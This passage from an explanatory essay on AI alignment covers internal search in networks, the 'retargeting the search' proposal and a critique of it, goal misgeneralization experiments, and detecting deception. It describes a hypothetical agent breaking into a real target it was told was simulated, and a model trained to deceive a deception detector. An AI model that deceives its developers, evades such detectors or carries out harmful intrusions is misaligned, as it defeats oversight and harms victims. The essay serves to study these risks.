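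An AI agent can cause the same harm whether it searches internally or follows habits. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that the target is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. If the agent ignores signs that the target is real and breaks in, the harm to the victim doesn't depend on whether the agent used search. But if the developers trained the agent on rewards as well as prediction, the break-in isn't evidence about what a pure predictor would do.

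### What changes without a central search

Some plans for making AI safe depend on finding a search inside the network. Wentworth proposed one such plan, called retargeting the search. If a network contained a general-purpose search that took its goal from one place, developers could find that place and insert their own goal. They would still have to specify a good goal, but they would no longer have to worry that training had produced a different one.

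A critic doubted that developers could redirect a network by changing the goal of its internal search. If the whole network were one search for a single goal, training might have tuned its heuristics so closely to that goal that they would be useless for any other. If the network instead used a search routine for many small problems, the part that chose the problems would determine what the network did, and changing the routine's goal would leave that part unchanged. Wentworth answered that developers should change only the goal of the outermost search and let that search set its own subgoals.

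The critic agreed that this might work in a network with that structure, but expected search to play a minor part in real systems. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares ten plans, or even a million, most of the important work is in coming up with them. Retargeting the final comparison would then leave the model choosing among plans generated in the same way as before.

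If a model has no central search, an inspection might find no explicit objective even if the model reliably pursues something. Researchers who studied the Sokoban agent in detail found its routes but no score for a whole route. Finding no objective would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that neither inspecting a model's internals nor testing its behavior can measure goal-directedness objectively.

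To detect deception, Shah and colleagues suggest looking for a model's knowledge that its developers wouldn't approve of what it is doing. A model that deceives its developers must in some sense have that knowledge, and researchers might be able to detect it even if the model has no separate goal to find. Shah and colleagues add that training against such a detector might produce a model that can deceive the detector too.

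More varied training can also change what a model pursues, without anyone having to locate the goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at a random spot in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents collect apples and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, because monsters had nearly always been present in training. Agents trained on 100-step games had also trained on play after the monsters were gone, and they went back to collecting apples.

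In both games, the researchers knew which feature to vary. In real training data, many features stay constant because nobody thinks to vary them. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange its user's meetings in restaurants, and keeps booking tables after the user asks for video calls.
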